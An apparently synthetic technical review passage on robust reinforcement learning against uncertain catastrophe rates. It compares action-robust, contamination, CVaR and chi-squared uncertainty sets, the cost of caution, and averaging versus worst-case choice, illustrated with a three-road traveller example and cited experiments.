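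Tessler and colleagues trained an attacker alongside the agent. Nie and colleagues avoided this because a second learner needs extra experience and computing. They used the agent's own value estimates to search for the most damaging change to each action, much as Q(κ) finds the worst action in its own table. The agent estimates its value both without disturbances and under the worst ones, and a weight ω sets how much each estimate counts.

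In tests on several continuous control tasks, Nie and colleagues report better robustness to different kinds of action disturbance, without losing performance when the task is undisturbed. But the two estimates sometimes call for opposite changes to the policy, a conflict that the 2019 result might seem to rule out. They warn that this can slow training and significantly reduce performance, so their method removes the conflicting part of each change before applying it. Designers can't count on robustness to action errors to come with better ordinary performance, though it may on some tasks.

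### Training on a model of the extremes

In the experiments so far, the designer had a wrong model of the disturbance. An agent with the right model can also prepare badly if it sees too few extreme outcomes during training. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) studied this problem in finance.

The agent has sold a call option on a share whose price starts at 100. After 63 trading days, it must pay any amount by which the price exceeds 140. It can protect itself by holding shares, and a neural network adjusts the holding every day. The danger is a sudden jump in the price, which typically multiplies it by about 1.5. Jumps occur about once in ten years on average, so about 2.5 percent of the simulated price paths contain one.

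Both policies in the comparison aim to minimise the average of the worst 0.1 percent of losses. With 100,000 training paths, only 100 losses enter this average. The standard method averages those 100 directly. The alternative comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating events beyond most of the available data. It chooses a lower threshold, fits a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above it, and calculates the average of the worst 0.1 percent from the curve. If the fit fails a statistical test at every threshold, the method uses the direct average instead.

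Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested both policies on 100,000 new paths. They then generated a second sample of 3,000 paths, all from the 0.1 percent with the largest option payouts, which requires simulating about three million paths. A negative loss in the table is a gain.

| Loss | Ordinary paths, direct average | Ordinary paths, fitted curve | Extreme paths, direct average | Extreme paths, fitted curve |
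|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The policies perform almost identically on ordinary paths, but on extreme ones the fitted curve reduces the mean loss by 43 percent. The ordinary test could hardly have detected this because only one path in a thousand is extreme, so a difference of 7.46 on those paths changes the overall mean by less than 0.01.

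Reweighting the table also gives an estimate of what would happen if such paths were more common than the model assumes. The policy trained with the fitted curve would be ahead by about 0.07 per path if they made up one path in a hundred, and by about 0.7 if they made up one in ten. This calculation assumes that only the frequency of the extreme paths changes. If real jumps were also larger than simulated ones, the 3,000 paths would not represent them.

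Both samples come from the market model used in training, with the same jump rate and distribution of jump sizes, so the experiment does not test a wrong model. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in risk under the original market distribution.

The size of the gain is uncertain because two of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. According to the table, the direct-average policy loses more than 49.22 on 5 percent of extreme paths. The ordinary sample should contain about 100 extreme paths, and therefore about five losses above 49.22. Its largest loss is 50.09, and a maximum that low would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred such samples.

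Pérez Mendoza and Godin also repeated the training with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 paths. The policy trained with the fitted curve did better on extreme paths at every size, but neither method improved steadily as the data increased. If a shortage of extreme losses fully explained the difference between the methods, the direct average should have benefited from having 400 of them instead of 50.

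In a separate comparison over four training runs, both methods minimised the average of the worst 0.1 percent of losses, and they ended with similar values. The fitted curve mainly made early training faster and more consistent. The largest losses and the largest payouts can occur on different paths, so a policy can do much better on the paths with the largest payouts without improving as much on those with the largest losses.

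### How far the results agree

The experiments support modeling a dangerous event even if its rate is uncertain. Klima and colleagues found this for attack rates near 0.1. The cliff grid shows that the benefit can be large when the event is common and the agent would otherwise walk along the edge. Overestimating the rate did little harm in Paul, Osborne and Whiteson's test with the four-legged robot.

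The recycling robot and warehouse experiments limit this conclusion. Their robust policies did worse than ordinary learning whenever the model was nearly right, so a margin chosen for a large error reduces performance when the error is small. The κ test and the tests on simulated robots don't contradict this, because exploration noise in the first and imperfect training in the second can hide the reduction.

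The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of assuming a rate that is too low but not zero. A designer who estimates 0.001 when the true rate is 0.01 may choose the wrong route even though the model includes the event. On the cliff grid, that mistake raises the average cost from 16.4 to 25.4. None of these experiments measured the effect of such a mistake on a learned policy, although the test would need only one more training run at the correct rate.

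## Why do conservative update rules protect against a wrong probability?

On the cliff grid, an agent that trains with Q(κ) at p = 0.1 predicts an average cost of 36 per episode. The actual average is 18.3 if the true probability is 0.01 and 17.1 if it is 0.001, so the forecast is too pessimistic in both cases. A conservative operator always overestimates the cost if the event is no more frequent than the agent assumed and its effects are no worse than the update rule allows for.

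### A floor under the true value

Let π be the policy learned at p, and let V_p and Q be the values to which Q(κ) converges. Suppose that in the true environment an intruder takes control in state s with probability q, no higher than p, and chooses some action b. The same Q-values then give

(1 − q) Q(s, π(s)) + q Q(s, b)
≥ (1 − q) Q(s, π(s)) + q min_a Q(s, a)
≥ (1 − p) Q(s, π(s)) + p min_a Q(s, a) = V_p(s)

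The first step holds because b can't be worse than the worst action. The second holds because raising the intruder's share from q to p moves weight from the agent's best action to its worst.

Recomputing every state's value in this way is called a backup. One backup under the true model therefore raises each value or leaves it unchanged. A backup only adds rewards to averages of later values, so raising those values can't lower the result, and further backups can't lower any value either. With repeated backups, the values approach the policy's true value V_q, so V_q(s) ≥ V_p(s) in every state.

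State A, at the cliff edge, has Q-values of 10, 4 and −90, held fixed in this example. An agent that assumes an attacker takes control with probability p = 0.1 values A at 0. If the attacker actually takes control half as often, A is worth 5. If a fault takes control at the assumed rate but picks actions at random, A is worth about 6.5.

The proof assumes little about the intruder except that the probability of a takeover, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds p. The intruder can be an attacker at one time and a jammed steering column at another. Takeovers don't have to be independent, and q can depend on the state, the time or the agent's history. Suppose a fault starts on one step in 1,000 and then has an even chance of continuing at each further step. Its average rate is about 0.002, but it breaks the condition at p = 0.1 because its probability rises to 0.5 once it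 has started.

The guarantee limits how low the value can fall, but it does not limit regret. At a true probability of 0.001, the agent trained at 0.1 does far better than predicted, but its cost is still higher than the matched policy's 14.2. The guarantee also no longer holds once the true probability q exceeds the assumed probability p. An agent trained at 0.01 has a predicted cost of 16.4, but its actual cost is 46 when the true probability is 0.1. The protection weakens gradually, since each extra 0.01 of takeover probability lowers the value of state A by 1.

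### The same rule as a game

Tessler and colleagues arrived at this structure independently in the work behind their robot experiments. Their probabilistic action-robust decision process values a policy by how well it does against the most damaging adversary that takes over with probability α. They prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal, and that it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary commits to a policy first.

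Only one controller acts at each step, so the adversary's most damaging action doesn't depend on what the agent would have done. The agent therefore doesn't need to randomise to avoid being predictable, as players do in many games. In their second model, the executed action is a blend of the agent's and the adversary's, so the adversary can gain from knowing the agent's move, and the best policy may have to be random.

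*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives an update of the same form as the κ rule for tasks with a fixed number of steps H. It describes an adversary that takes control "with probability at most ρ". The probability is an upper limit because the problem setup gives weight 1 − ρ to the agent's chosen policy and weight ρ to an arbitrary second policy. If the second policy mostly copies the first, the agent effectively loses control less often than ρ. The worst case therefore also covers every lower takeover rate.

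The floor applies to the exact robust value, but a table of estimates learned from limited training may be too high. Liu and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every value. With high probability, the current policy's robust value is above the pessimistic estimate, so that estimate is a floor that also accounts for learning error.

The added protection requires almost no extra data. For S states and A actions, the number of episodes needed to come within a small error ε of the best robust value grows as SAH³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, just as in ordinary learning. However, the algorithm needs a simulator that carries out the adversary's actions, while Q(κ) can learn without any takeovers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the algorithm converged much faster than Klima and colleagues' method.

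### Robust decision processes and contamination

The κ rule is one member of a large family. In a robust decision process, the designer gives each state and action an uncertainty set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in it. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the robust Bellman equation, which defines the best robust values:

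Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min_{P ∈ U(s, a)} Σ P(s′) V(s′), where V(s′) = max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

If the worst case for each state and action can be chosen separately, this equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. The policy still achieves at least its robust value in any environment inside the set.

Tessler and colleagues show that their first model belongs to this family. A single number, α, defines its whole uncertainty set. They consider this a major advantage, because designers often don't know how to choose a set, but also a restriction, because the set leaves out many disturbances (a rockfall, for example).

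The contamination set does include rockfalls. It comes from robust statistics, where Peter Huber used it in 1965 for data with a small share of arbitrary errors. If f is the next-state distribution in the training world, the set consists of all mixtures

(1 − R) f + R h

where h may be any distribution over states. Every event model with a rate up to R is in it. To represent an event with rate q and effect g, choose h = (1 − q/R) f + (q/R) g. The mixture then reduces to (1 − q) f + q g, the mixture model of Frank and colleagues. A designer who uses this set needs an upper limit on the rate and doesn't have to know what the event does or where it strikes.

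Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, turned the set into a version of Q-learning, the robust learner of the Frozen Lake, Cart-Pole and Taxi tests. The worst possible h sends the agent to the lowest-valued state with certainty. For rewards, the target is therefore

r + γ(1 − R) V(s′) + γR min_x V(x)

Wang and Zou work with costs, so their formula has a maximum in place of the minimum. The method needs no more memory than ordinary Q-learning and converges as fast, up to a constant factor. If the training world already contains events at rate p, the contamination adds to that rate, and the set includes rates up to roughly p + R.

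### The same penalty for every action

The term γR min_x V(x) is the same for every state and action. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward shifts all values equally and does not change which action is best. Without this term, the target is r + γ(1 − R)V(s′), the ordinary target with a lower discount factor. The robust policy is therefore the one ordinary Q-learning would find with discount γ(1 − R). With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.01, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

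The two cliff states, A and B, show the difference from the κ rule. The best action is worth 10 at A and 7 at B. Suppose the lowest state value on the grid is −90.

| Update rule | Target for the move to A | Target for the move to B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9 | 6 | A |
| Q(κ), p = 0.1 | −1 | 5.8 | B |
| Contamination, R = 0.1 | −1 | −3.7 | A |

Both robust rules give A the same target. But the contamination rule also assumes that an agent at B may end up at the bottom of the cliff, so moving inland gains nothing. The κ rule can steer the agent away from the edge because its penalty depends on the next state.

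A traveller whose training model leaves out rockfalls, and who sets R = 0.01, calculates a worst-case cost of 20 for the short road, 22 for the middle road and 24 for the long road, and so takes the short road. If the true probability is 0.01, the short road costs exactly 20 and the guarantee holds, although the middle road would have cost 13.

Contamination can even make an agent more reckless. Suppose the agent that earns 1 per step at risky work or 0.9 per step at safe work knows that risky work has a 0.0015 probability per step of breaking it down for good. With γ = 0.99, risky work is worth 87.1 and safe work 90, so the agent chooses safe work. With R = 0.01, the robust values are 46.8 for risky work and 45.2 for safe work, so it switches to risky work. In the contaminated model, a disaster may strike whatever the agent does, so it expects less future reward and has less to lose from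 a breakdown.

In tasks with an end point, however, the constant counts once for every move before the end, so it acts as an extra penalty per step and makes the agent prefer shorter routes. On the cliff grid, if the training model contains no accidents, the agent walks along the edge however large R is, because that route is the shortest.

Wang and Zou's robust learner trained with random jumps and earned more than ordinary Q-learning in a world without them. The update rule contains no information about which actions are dangerous, so the gain must have come from the shorter horizon, the penalty per step or the learning process itself. Comparing the robust method with ordinary Q-learning at a lower discount factor would be a useful check.

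The equivalence is exact only if the agent can pick the best action in each state separately, as it can with a table. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) extends contamination to methods that adjust a policy's parameters directly, including those of neural networks. Its formula discounts future visits to states by γ(1 − R), as the equivalence implies, but has a second part that improves behaviour starting from the worst state. The weight of this part relative to the ordinary starting point is γR/(1 − γ), which is 0.99 when γ = 0.99 and R = 0.01. A small network that can't act well everywhere will therefore give up some ordinary performance to recover better after a disaster.

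Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026) apply the contamination model to mazes in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*. A language model reads a description of the task and predicts the Q-values, and robust Q-learning starts from that prediction. They also derive a statistical bound on the remaining error, which the designer can use to decide when to stop training. The bound certifies that the agent has nearly reached the robust values for the chosen R, but it doesn't test whether R was a sensible choice.

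### Making the penalty depend on the danger

Uniform penalties aren't peculiar to contamination. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, study sets that contain every transition model within a fixed distance, or radius, of the training model. They show that planning for the worst model is the same as ordinary planning with a penalty on each action:

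penalty(s, a) = γ × radius(s, a) × spread of V

The spread measures how much the value function varies between states. If the radius is the same everywhere, the penalty is too, and the discount factor doesn't change. The robust policy is therefore the same as the ordinary one, but with a lower predicted return. Kumar and colleagues' formula requires a radius small enough that all the altered probabilities remain valid.

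Designers can make the penalty informative by setting a different radius, or a different R, for each action. On the three routes, an R of 0.01 for the short road, 0.001 for the middle and 0 for the long gives worst-case costs of 20, 13 and 14, so the traveller takes the middle road. The simplified numbers for the recycling robot also vary by action, with a weight of 0.4 on the worst outcome of searching and no weight on the worst outcome of waiting. But the designer then has to know how dangerous each action is relative to the others, which contamination was supposed to make unnecessary.

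Excluding impossible transitions is another way to make the penalty depend on where the agent goes, as it does in the κ rule. For example, an agent ten squares from the cliff can't fall off in one move. Kumar and colleagues allow for such restrictions. The spread then covers only states that the agent can reach next, so it is large beside the cliff and small inland, and the penalty varies with it.

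Their paper also covers s-rectangular sets, in which all the actions in a state share one error budget. The penalty is then smaller if the agent spreads its choices across actions. Under the usual Euclidean distance, choosing evenly between two actions reduces it by about 29 percent. For example, a traveller who splits trips between two roads loses less from a mistake about either one. The best robust policy may therefore be a random mixture of actions.

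### Which set is more conservative?

Total variation is another common way to measure the distance between models. It is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The total-variation set contains the contamination set of the same size, as Wang and Zou observe in their Remark 1. It is at least as conservative, because the worst case over a larger set can't be better than the worst case over part of it. Wang and Zou mistakenly conclude that it is less conservative.

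Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and the worst state is worth −90. Contamination with R = 0.1 moves a tenth of each ordinary outcome's probability to the worst state, which gives a value of −4.5. A total-variation set of size 0.1 allows the whole 0.1 to be taken from the better outcome, which gives −5. If an action has only one ordinary outcome, the two sets give the same value.

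Greater caution doesn't have to mean slower learning. Chen and colleagues report that, with a simulator that can sample any state and action, planning against a total-variation set never needs more data than ordinary learning, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.99 and a set of size 0.1, it needs about a tenth as much. They attribute this to the smaller range of the robust values, which makes errors in the estimated probabilities matter less. The discount equivalence suggests instead that the problem is easier to learn because the agent is short-sighted. At R = 0.1, the contaminated agent looks only about nine steps ahead.

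### Protection against relative errors

Contamination adds the same amount of probability to every danger, but people who estimate rare events more often know their figure to within a factor of, say, three. For errors of that kind, the counterpart to contamination is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's option-trading policies minimised CVaR with α = 0.001.

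CVaR is also the highest expected loss that can result from multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. The expected loss is highest when the probabilities of the worst outcomes are multiplied by the full 1/α until they add up to 1. Those outcomes are the worst fraction α of the original distribution, and CVaR is their average loss. The guarantee therefore depends on relative rather than absolute error: if the true probability of every outcome is at most 1/α times the assumed one, the policy's true expected loss can't exceed its CVaR.

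With p = 0.001 and α = 1/3, the short road has a CVaR of 10 + 1,000 × 0.003 = 13. The middle road, with a tenth of the exposure, has a CVaR of 12 + 1,000 × 0.0003 = 12.3, and the long road has 14. The traveller takes the middle road, and would for any α between 0.05 and 0.45.

A third kind of set, based on the χ² divergence, lies between the two. It limits the sum of (P − P₀)²/P₀ over all outcomes to σ, where P₀ is the assumed probability and P the altered one. If a single event has assumed probability p, its altered probability can be at most p + √(σp(1 − p)). The table compares the three rules, each adjusted to make a rockfall about three times as likely on the short road. Each cell gives the worst-case probability of a rockfall and the resulting cost.

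| Rule | Short road | Middle road | Long road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.001; 11.0 | 0.0001; 12.1 | 0; 14.0 | Short |
| Contamination, R = 0.002 | 0.003; 13.0 | 0.0021; 14.1 | 0.002; 16.0 | Short |
| χ², σ = 0.004 | 0.003; 13.0 | 0.0007; 12.7 | 0; 14.0 | Middle |
| CVaR, α = 1/3 | 0.003; 13.0 | 0.0003; 12.3 | 0; 14.0 | Middle |

All three rules prepare the traveller for the short road being three times as dangerous as assumed. Under contamination, however, the traveller must also treat the middle road as 21 times as dangerous as assumed, which removes the reason for taking it. The other two rules preserve the difference in danger between the roads. They also keep an event's probability at zero if it was assumed to be zero.

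In a task with many steps, the designer must decide whether the factor 1/α applies to each step or to the whole task. Yinlam Chow and colleagues showed in 2015 that the CVaR of the total cost corresponds to an error budget for the whole task. The adversary may raise the probabilities at any step, but the factors along a trajectory must never multiply to more than 1/α. If it triples the probability of an early event at α = 1/3, it cannot raise the probabilities of later events on that trajectory, so a planner computing the worst case must track the remaining budget.

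This budget covers a rockfall rate that is three times too low if the first rockfall ends the trip. No trajectory then becomes more than three times as likely, so CVaR at α = 1/3 is enough. If the vehicle can carry on and be hit again, the budget is too small. On a 20-step trip, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.003 per step makes any particular pair of rockfalls nearly nine times as likely. The designer then needs a smaller α, or a factor of three at every step.

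Planning against a χ² set can also require more data. Chen and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the estimated model, which can produce much larger errors in the robust values. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 1, learning the best robust policy takes about 100 times as much data as ordinary learning, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With σ = 0.004, as in the table, it takes between about 1.4 and 7 times as much, based on the known bounds.

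## What does caution cost, and how much of it is enough?

For every conservative rule, the designer must choose a number, whether R, α, σ or the assumed probability p. The safety margin is the amount by which the p used in training exceeds the best estimate. The agent gives up some reward whenever the event is rarer than assumed, but its losses stay at or below the forecast as long as the true probability is no higher than p.

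### The premium

If the traveller's best estimate of 0.001 is correct, the premium is the regret of the chosen road, which is 0 per trip for the short road, 1.1 for the middle and 3 for the long. The traveller switches roads only when p passes 0.0022 and 0.02, so raising p from 0.003 to 0.019 leaves the premium unchanged, but raising it from 0.019 to 0.021 increases the premium from 1.1 to 3.

The middle road is worth taking if a higher probability of catastrophe is likely enough. It does 1.1 worse than the short road if the true probability is 0.001 and 25 better if it is 0.03. If these are the only two possibilities, the middle road does better on average when the chance that the true probability is 0.03 exceeds 1.1/26.1, or about 4 percent.

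The same calculation works for learned policies. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) trained groups of agents against uncertainty sets of different sizes. In an unchanged environment, the average return fell from 0.366 without protection to between 0.33 and 0.35 with it. Under a large change in the transition probabilities, a set of size 0.1 raised the average return from 0.037 to 0.214. If the environment either stays the same or changes this much, training with that set gives a higher return on average once the chance of the change exceeds about 8 to 17 percent. Doubling the set size to 0.2 added only another 0.040 under the large change.

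Guarding against a wider range of probabilities can also sacrifice more performance. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) tested a gambler who plans for a 60 percent chance of winning each bet and then plays at actual chances from 20 to 80 percent. Planning for a wider range helped when the actual chance was 60 percent or lower, but could reduce performance when it was higher.

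### How fast the price grows

*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) puts an upper limit on the performance lost to caution in a standard engineering problem. A controller steers a system that responds linearly to its commands and to random disturbances, and performance is measured by a quadratic penalty on the system's states and the commands. The designer knows the system but has only N samples of the disturbances. The robust controller is designed to handle every zero-mean distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of those samples. This distance depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

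They compare this controller with an ideal one designed for the true distribution. The robust controller's extra cost, as a fraction of the ideal cost, is at most

2ρ(2b + ρ) / v

Here b is the largest standard deviation of the sampled disturbances in any direction, and v is the smallest true variance. For small ρ the limit grows in proportion to ρ, and for large ρ it grows with the square. If all the variances are 1, it gives these figures:

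| Size of the set, ρ | Extra cost at most |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 percent |
| 0.1 | 42 percent |
| 1 | 600 percent |
| 3 | 3,000 percent |

The result assumes that the set contains the true distribution and that large disturbances are rarer than under a normal distribution. Ensuring that the set contains the true distribution takes many samples. The disturbances in the simulation had 14 components, so halving a small permitted extra cost would take about 16,000 (2¹⁴) times as many samples. The simulation didn't meet either requirement, but the limit still captured how the extra cost grew.

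This framework handles rare catastrophes poorly. Suppose the samples contain only ordinary disturbances, with a standard deviation of 1, while the true distribution also has a shock of size 100 with probability 0.001. The set must have a size of about 3 to include the true distribution, and the guarantee then limits the cost only to about 31 times the ideal one. The actual ratio could be far lower, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

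Some caution can also improve performance. In the simulation, with only 50 or 100 samples, increasing ρ from a very small value at first reduced the true cost. A controller optimised for a small sample overfits to chance features of that sample, and the margin counteracts this. With many more samples, any increase in ρ raised the cost.

### What a clean record can justify

A designer can base the margin on past trips. If the event has probability q per trip, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

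q ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper bound on q after n trips without an event. If q were higher, n trips in a row without an event would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

The short road is best when q is below 0.0022, so the traveller needs about 1,350 clean trips to justify it. About 150 bring the bound below 0.02, which is enough to justify the middle road over the long one. These must be trips on the short road, where the event has its full probability. A clean trip on the middle road provides about a tenth as much evidence, and a trip on the long road provides none, so a traveller who starts on the long road and waits for proof will never leave it.

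The 95 percent confidence level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives medical researchers a formula for other levels. At 99 percent, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the traveller needs about 2,070 clean trips for the short road and 230 for the middle one. The thresholds also depend on the size of the loss. If a rockfall caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the short road would need about 13,500 clean trips at 95 percent.

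*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no events" in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. A traveller should ask similar questions. If all 1,350 trips took place in one dry summer, they are not 1,350 independent trials, and they reveal little about the spring.

Using the upper bound as the assumed probability can also be needlessly cautious. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators use 3/n to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials, and that the result may be higher than the real frequency. After 1,000 trips without a catastrophe, the traveller's bound is 0.003, so the traveller takes the middle road. If the true probability is 0.0001, this choice costs 1.91 more per trip than necessary.

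A traveller who wants the lowest average cost should use an average estimate instead of an upper bound. If every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, the average estimate after n clean trips is 1/(n + 2), about a third of the bound. A traveller using this estimate would take the short road after about 450 trips. But that starting assumption is odd for rockfalls, because it treats a probability near 0.5 as being as plausible as one near 0.001.

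### Rates too low to observe

The 3/n bound uses only the fact that no trial failed. If the tester can also measure how close each trial came to failure, the same number of trials can support a more precise estimate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models, which may behave well in a test of a thousand queries but fail at least once in millions.

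The same query can produce different answers, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues estimated these probabilities, which can be tiny but still differ greatly between queries. They converted each probability P into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P), and took the ten highest-scoring queries. Extreme value theory suggests that, for high enough scores,

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + c

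They fitted a and c to the ten queries and extended the line to predict how often much more dangerous queries would appear.

In one test, researchers predicted the share of queries above a danger threshold so high that they expected fewer than one query in the test set to exceed it. Their predictions were typically off by a factor of about seven with 100 test queries and about six with 1,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was typically off by a factor of thousands. In another test, they predicted the highest probability of harm among up to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

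An error of a factor of six would still matter to the traveller. The middle road is best over a ninefold range, from 0.0022 to 0.02, so even if the estimate is in the centre of that range, the true probability could lie outside it. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. The method doesn't account for users who change their behaviour. It also needs a graded measure of danger. A road authority might use the size of the stones that reach the road each day, but a record of whether rocks fell isn't enough.

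### Averaging over beliefs

The designer often has several plausible values for q and some idea of how likely each is. Suppose the traveller gives a 90 percent chance to 0.001 and a 10 percent chance to 0.03. A traveller who plans with the most likely value, 0.001, would choose the short road, but one who plans with the mean, 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.0039, would choose the middle road. Averaged over both possibilities, the short road costs 13.9, the middle road 12.39 and the long road 14.

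The weights don't have to be precise, because the middle road is the best choice on average for any weight on 0.03 between about 4 and 66 percent. The traveller can also revise the weights with experience. After about 32 trips without incident on the short road, or 320 on the middle one, the weight on 0.03 falls below 4 percent and the short road becomes the better choice.

For losses that simply add up, the mean is all the traveller needs to compare fixed routes. Over 100 exposures the expected number of rockfalls is 0.39, however the belief divides between the two values. The mean is misleading if the first rockfall destroys the vehicle for good, because survival doesn't fall in a straight line as q rises. A constant probability of 0.0039 implies a 68 percent chance of surviving 100 exposures. The correct average is

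0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

| Exposures | Survival at the mean rate | Average survival | Constant rate with the same survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 percent | 99.6 percent | 0.0039 |
| 100 | 68 percent | 82 percent | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | 2 percent | 33 percent | 0.0011 |

The last column shows that no single p represents this belief for every length of trip. An agent that trains at p = 0.0039 behaves as if the rate were drawn again from the two values at every step. The road actually has one fixed rate, but the agent doesn't know which of the two it is.

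The remedy is to draw q once for each simulated run. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train agents this way in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They fit 100 models to the same recorded data and pick one at random for each simulated run, whereas some earlier methods picked a new one at every step. Their agents also remember the run so far, so they can learn which model they are probably in.

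### Preparing for the worst case in a set

A designer who doesn't trust any weights can instead choose a set of plausible values of q and take the road with the lowest worst-case cost. If q may be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.03, the short road costs up to 40, the middle road up to 15 and the long road always 14, so the designer takes the long road. Under the 90–10 belief, the long road costs 1.61 more per trip than the middle road.

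The result depends on the size of the set. If its upper end were 0.019 instead of 0.03, the worst-case rule would pick the middle road. Designers can use data to choose the size in several ways. Grand-Clément describes adjusting it for each transition according to how often that transition appears in the data. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates many estimates of each action's value and draws an ellipsoid meant to cover a chosen share of them.

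Another common method splits the data into groups and measures how much they differ. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, point out that a set defined only by distance may include absurd cases, such as people with negative ages. They instead fit causal equations to each group, such as each city, and let each coefficient vary between the lowest and highest values found. The resulting set is more realistic, but the designer has to know which variables influence which. The method also helps little with an event that no group has experienced, because its estimated frequency is then zero in every group.

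*Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that nobody can calculate the best size for the ambiguity set (the set of probability distributions a controller is designed to handle) in practice, because that would require knowing the true distribution. In its simulations, enlarging the set first improved performance and then, for several controllers, made it worse. Controllers designed to limit regret were less prone to excessive caution than one designed to limit worst-case cost.

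In the three-road example, minimizing the largest possible regret leads to a different choice than minimizing the worst-case cost. For q between 0.001 and 0.03, the largest possible regret is 26 on the short road, 1.1 on the middle road and 3 on the long road, so the regret rule selects the middle road without using any weights. The worst-case rule selects the long road because its worst-case cost is 1 point lower than the middle road's. That rule doesn't take into account that the long road's cost is 1.9 points higher than the middle road's when q is 0.001.

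### Enlarging the set during training

A large set can also make learning harder. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small set and enlarge it as training proceeds. After each round, they update its size ε by

ε ← ε + λ[ 2c(ε_max − ε) − βγ/(1 − γ) ]

The first term in the brackets moves the set's size towards the designer's target, ε_max, with strength c. The second slows the growth when β is large, where β is how much a slightly larger set would reduce the worst-case value at a typical step. λ controls the speed of the adjustment.

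Simulated walking robots were tested under disturbances that didn't occur in training. On the Hopper task, with 10 percent of actions replaced by random ones, ordinary training scored about 790, training with a large fixed set 353 and the gradual method 963. The fixed set did worse than ordinary training in many of the tests, though on another robot, HalfCheetah, it did slightly better when the physics changed. Because agents trained with the fixed set often did worse even under disturbances, part of the reward they lost was probably due to unstable learning rather than safer behaviour.

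The designer still has to decide how much caution is enough by choosing ε_max and c. The schedule may also stop before ε reaches ε_max, because the two terms in the brackets cancel when ε is still βγ/(2c(1 − γ)) short of it. With γ = 0.99, β = 1 and c = 1,000, the shortfall is about 0.05, so a designer who asks for a set of size 0.2 gets worst-case training over a set of only about 0.15.

### The dispute between averaging and worst-case choice

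Ni and colleagues argue for averaging with an example in which an agent can choose between two slot machines 100 times. It has data showing that the first pays out half the time, but no data on the second. A sufficiently cautious agent always plays the first, while an averaging agent tries the second, losing a little if it is worse and gaining much more if it is a lot better.

The usual defence of caution is that a learning agent tends to overrate actions missing from its data, and that trying them may be unsafe. Ni and colleagues accept that the first problem is serious, but found that long simulated runs reduce it because the agent then relies less on its own estimates of distant rewards. Averaging already accounts for the second problem if the agent's models include a fatal outcome with a reasonable probability. But if none of its 100 models includes one, the agent will try the action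 as if it were safe.

Ni and colleagues' experiments support both sides. Across 33 datasets of recorded robot behaviour, their averaging method set a new best score on seven. But in each of the four groups of tasks, at least one conservative method had a higher average score. The gap was narrow in one group (83.6 versus 80.1) and wide in another (64.9 versus 28.8). In the group with the narrow gap, adding a mild penalty for uncertainty to the averaging method made almost no difference, while the strongest penalty lowered its score from 80.1 to 57.4. On one dataset, though, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues tuned each method's settings in the true environment, as is usual in this field, but a designer preparing for an unseen catastrophe can't do that.

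The objection to worst-case choice is that it picks the long road for the traveller whether 0.03 has a 10 percent or a one-in-a-million chance of being the true probability. Averaging takes that chance into account, but its choice between the short and middle roads depends on whether the chance is above or below 4 percent, which nobody can check for an event they have never seen. Defenders of averaging can answer that worst-case choice also requires a judgement, and a cruder one, about whether to include 0.03 in the set of possible probabilities.

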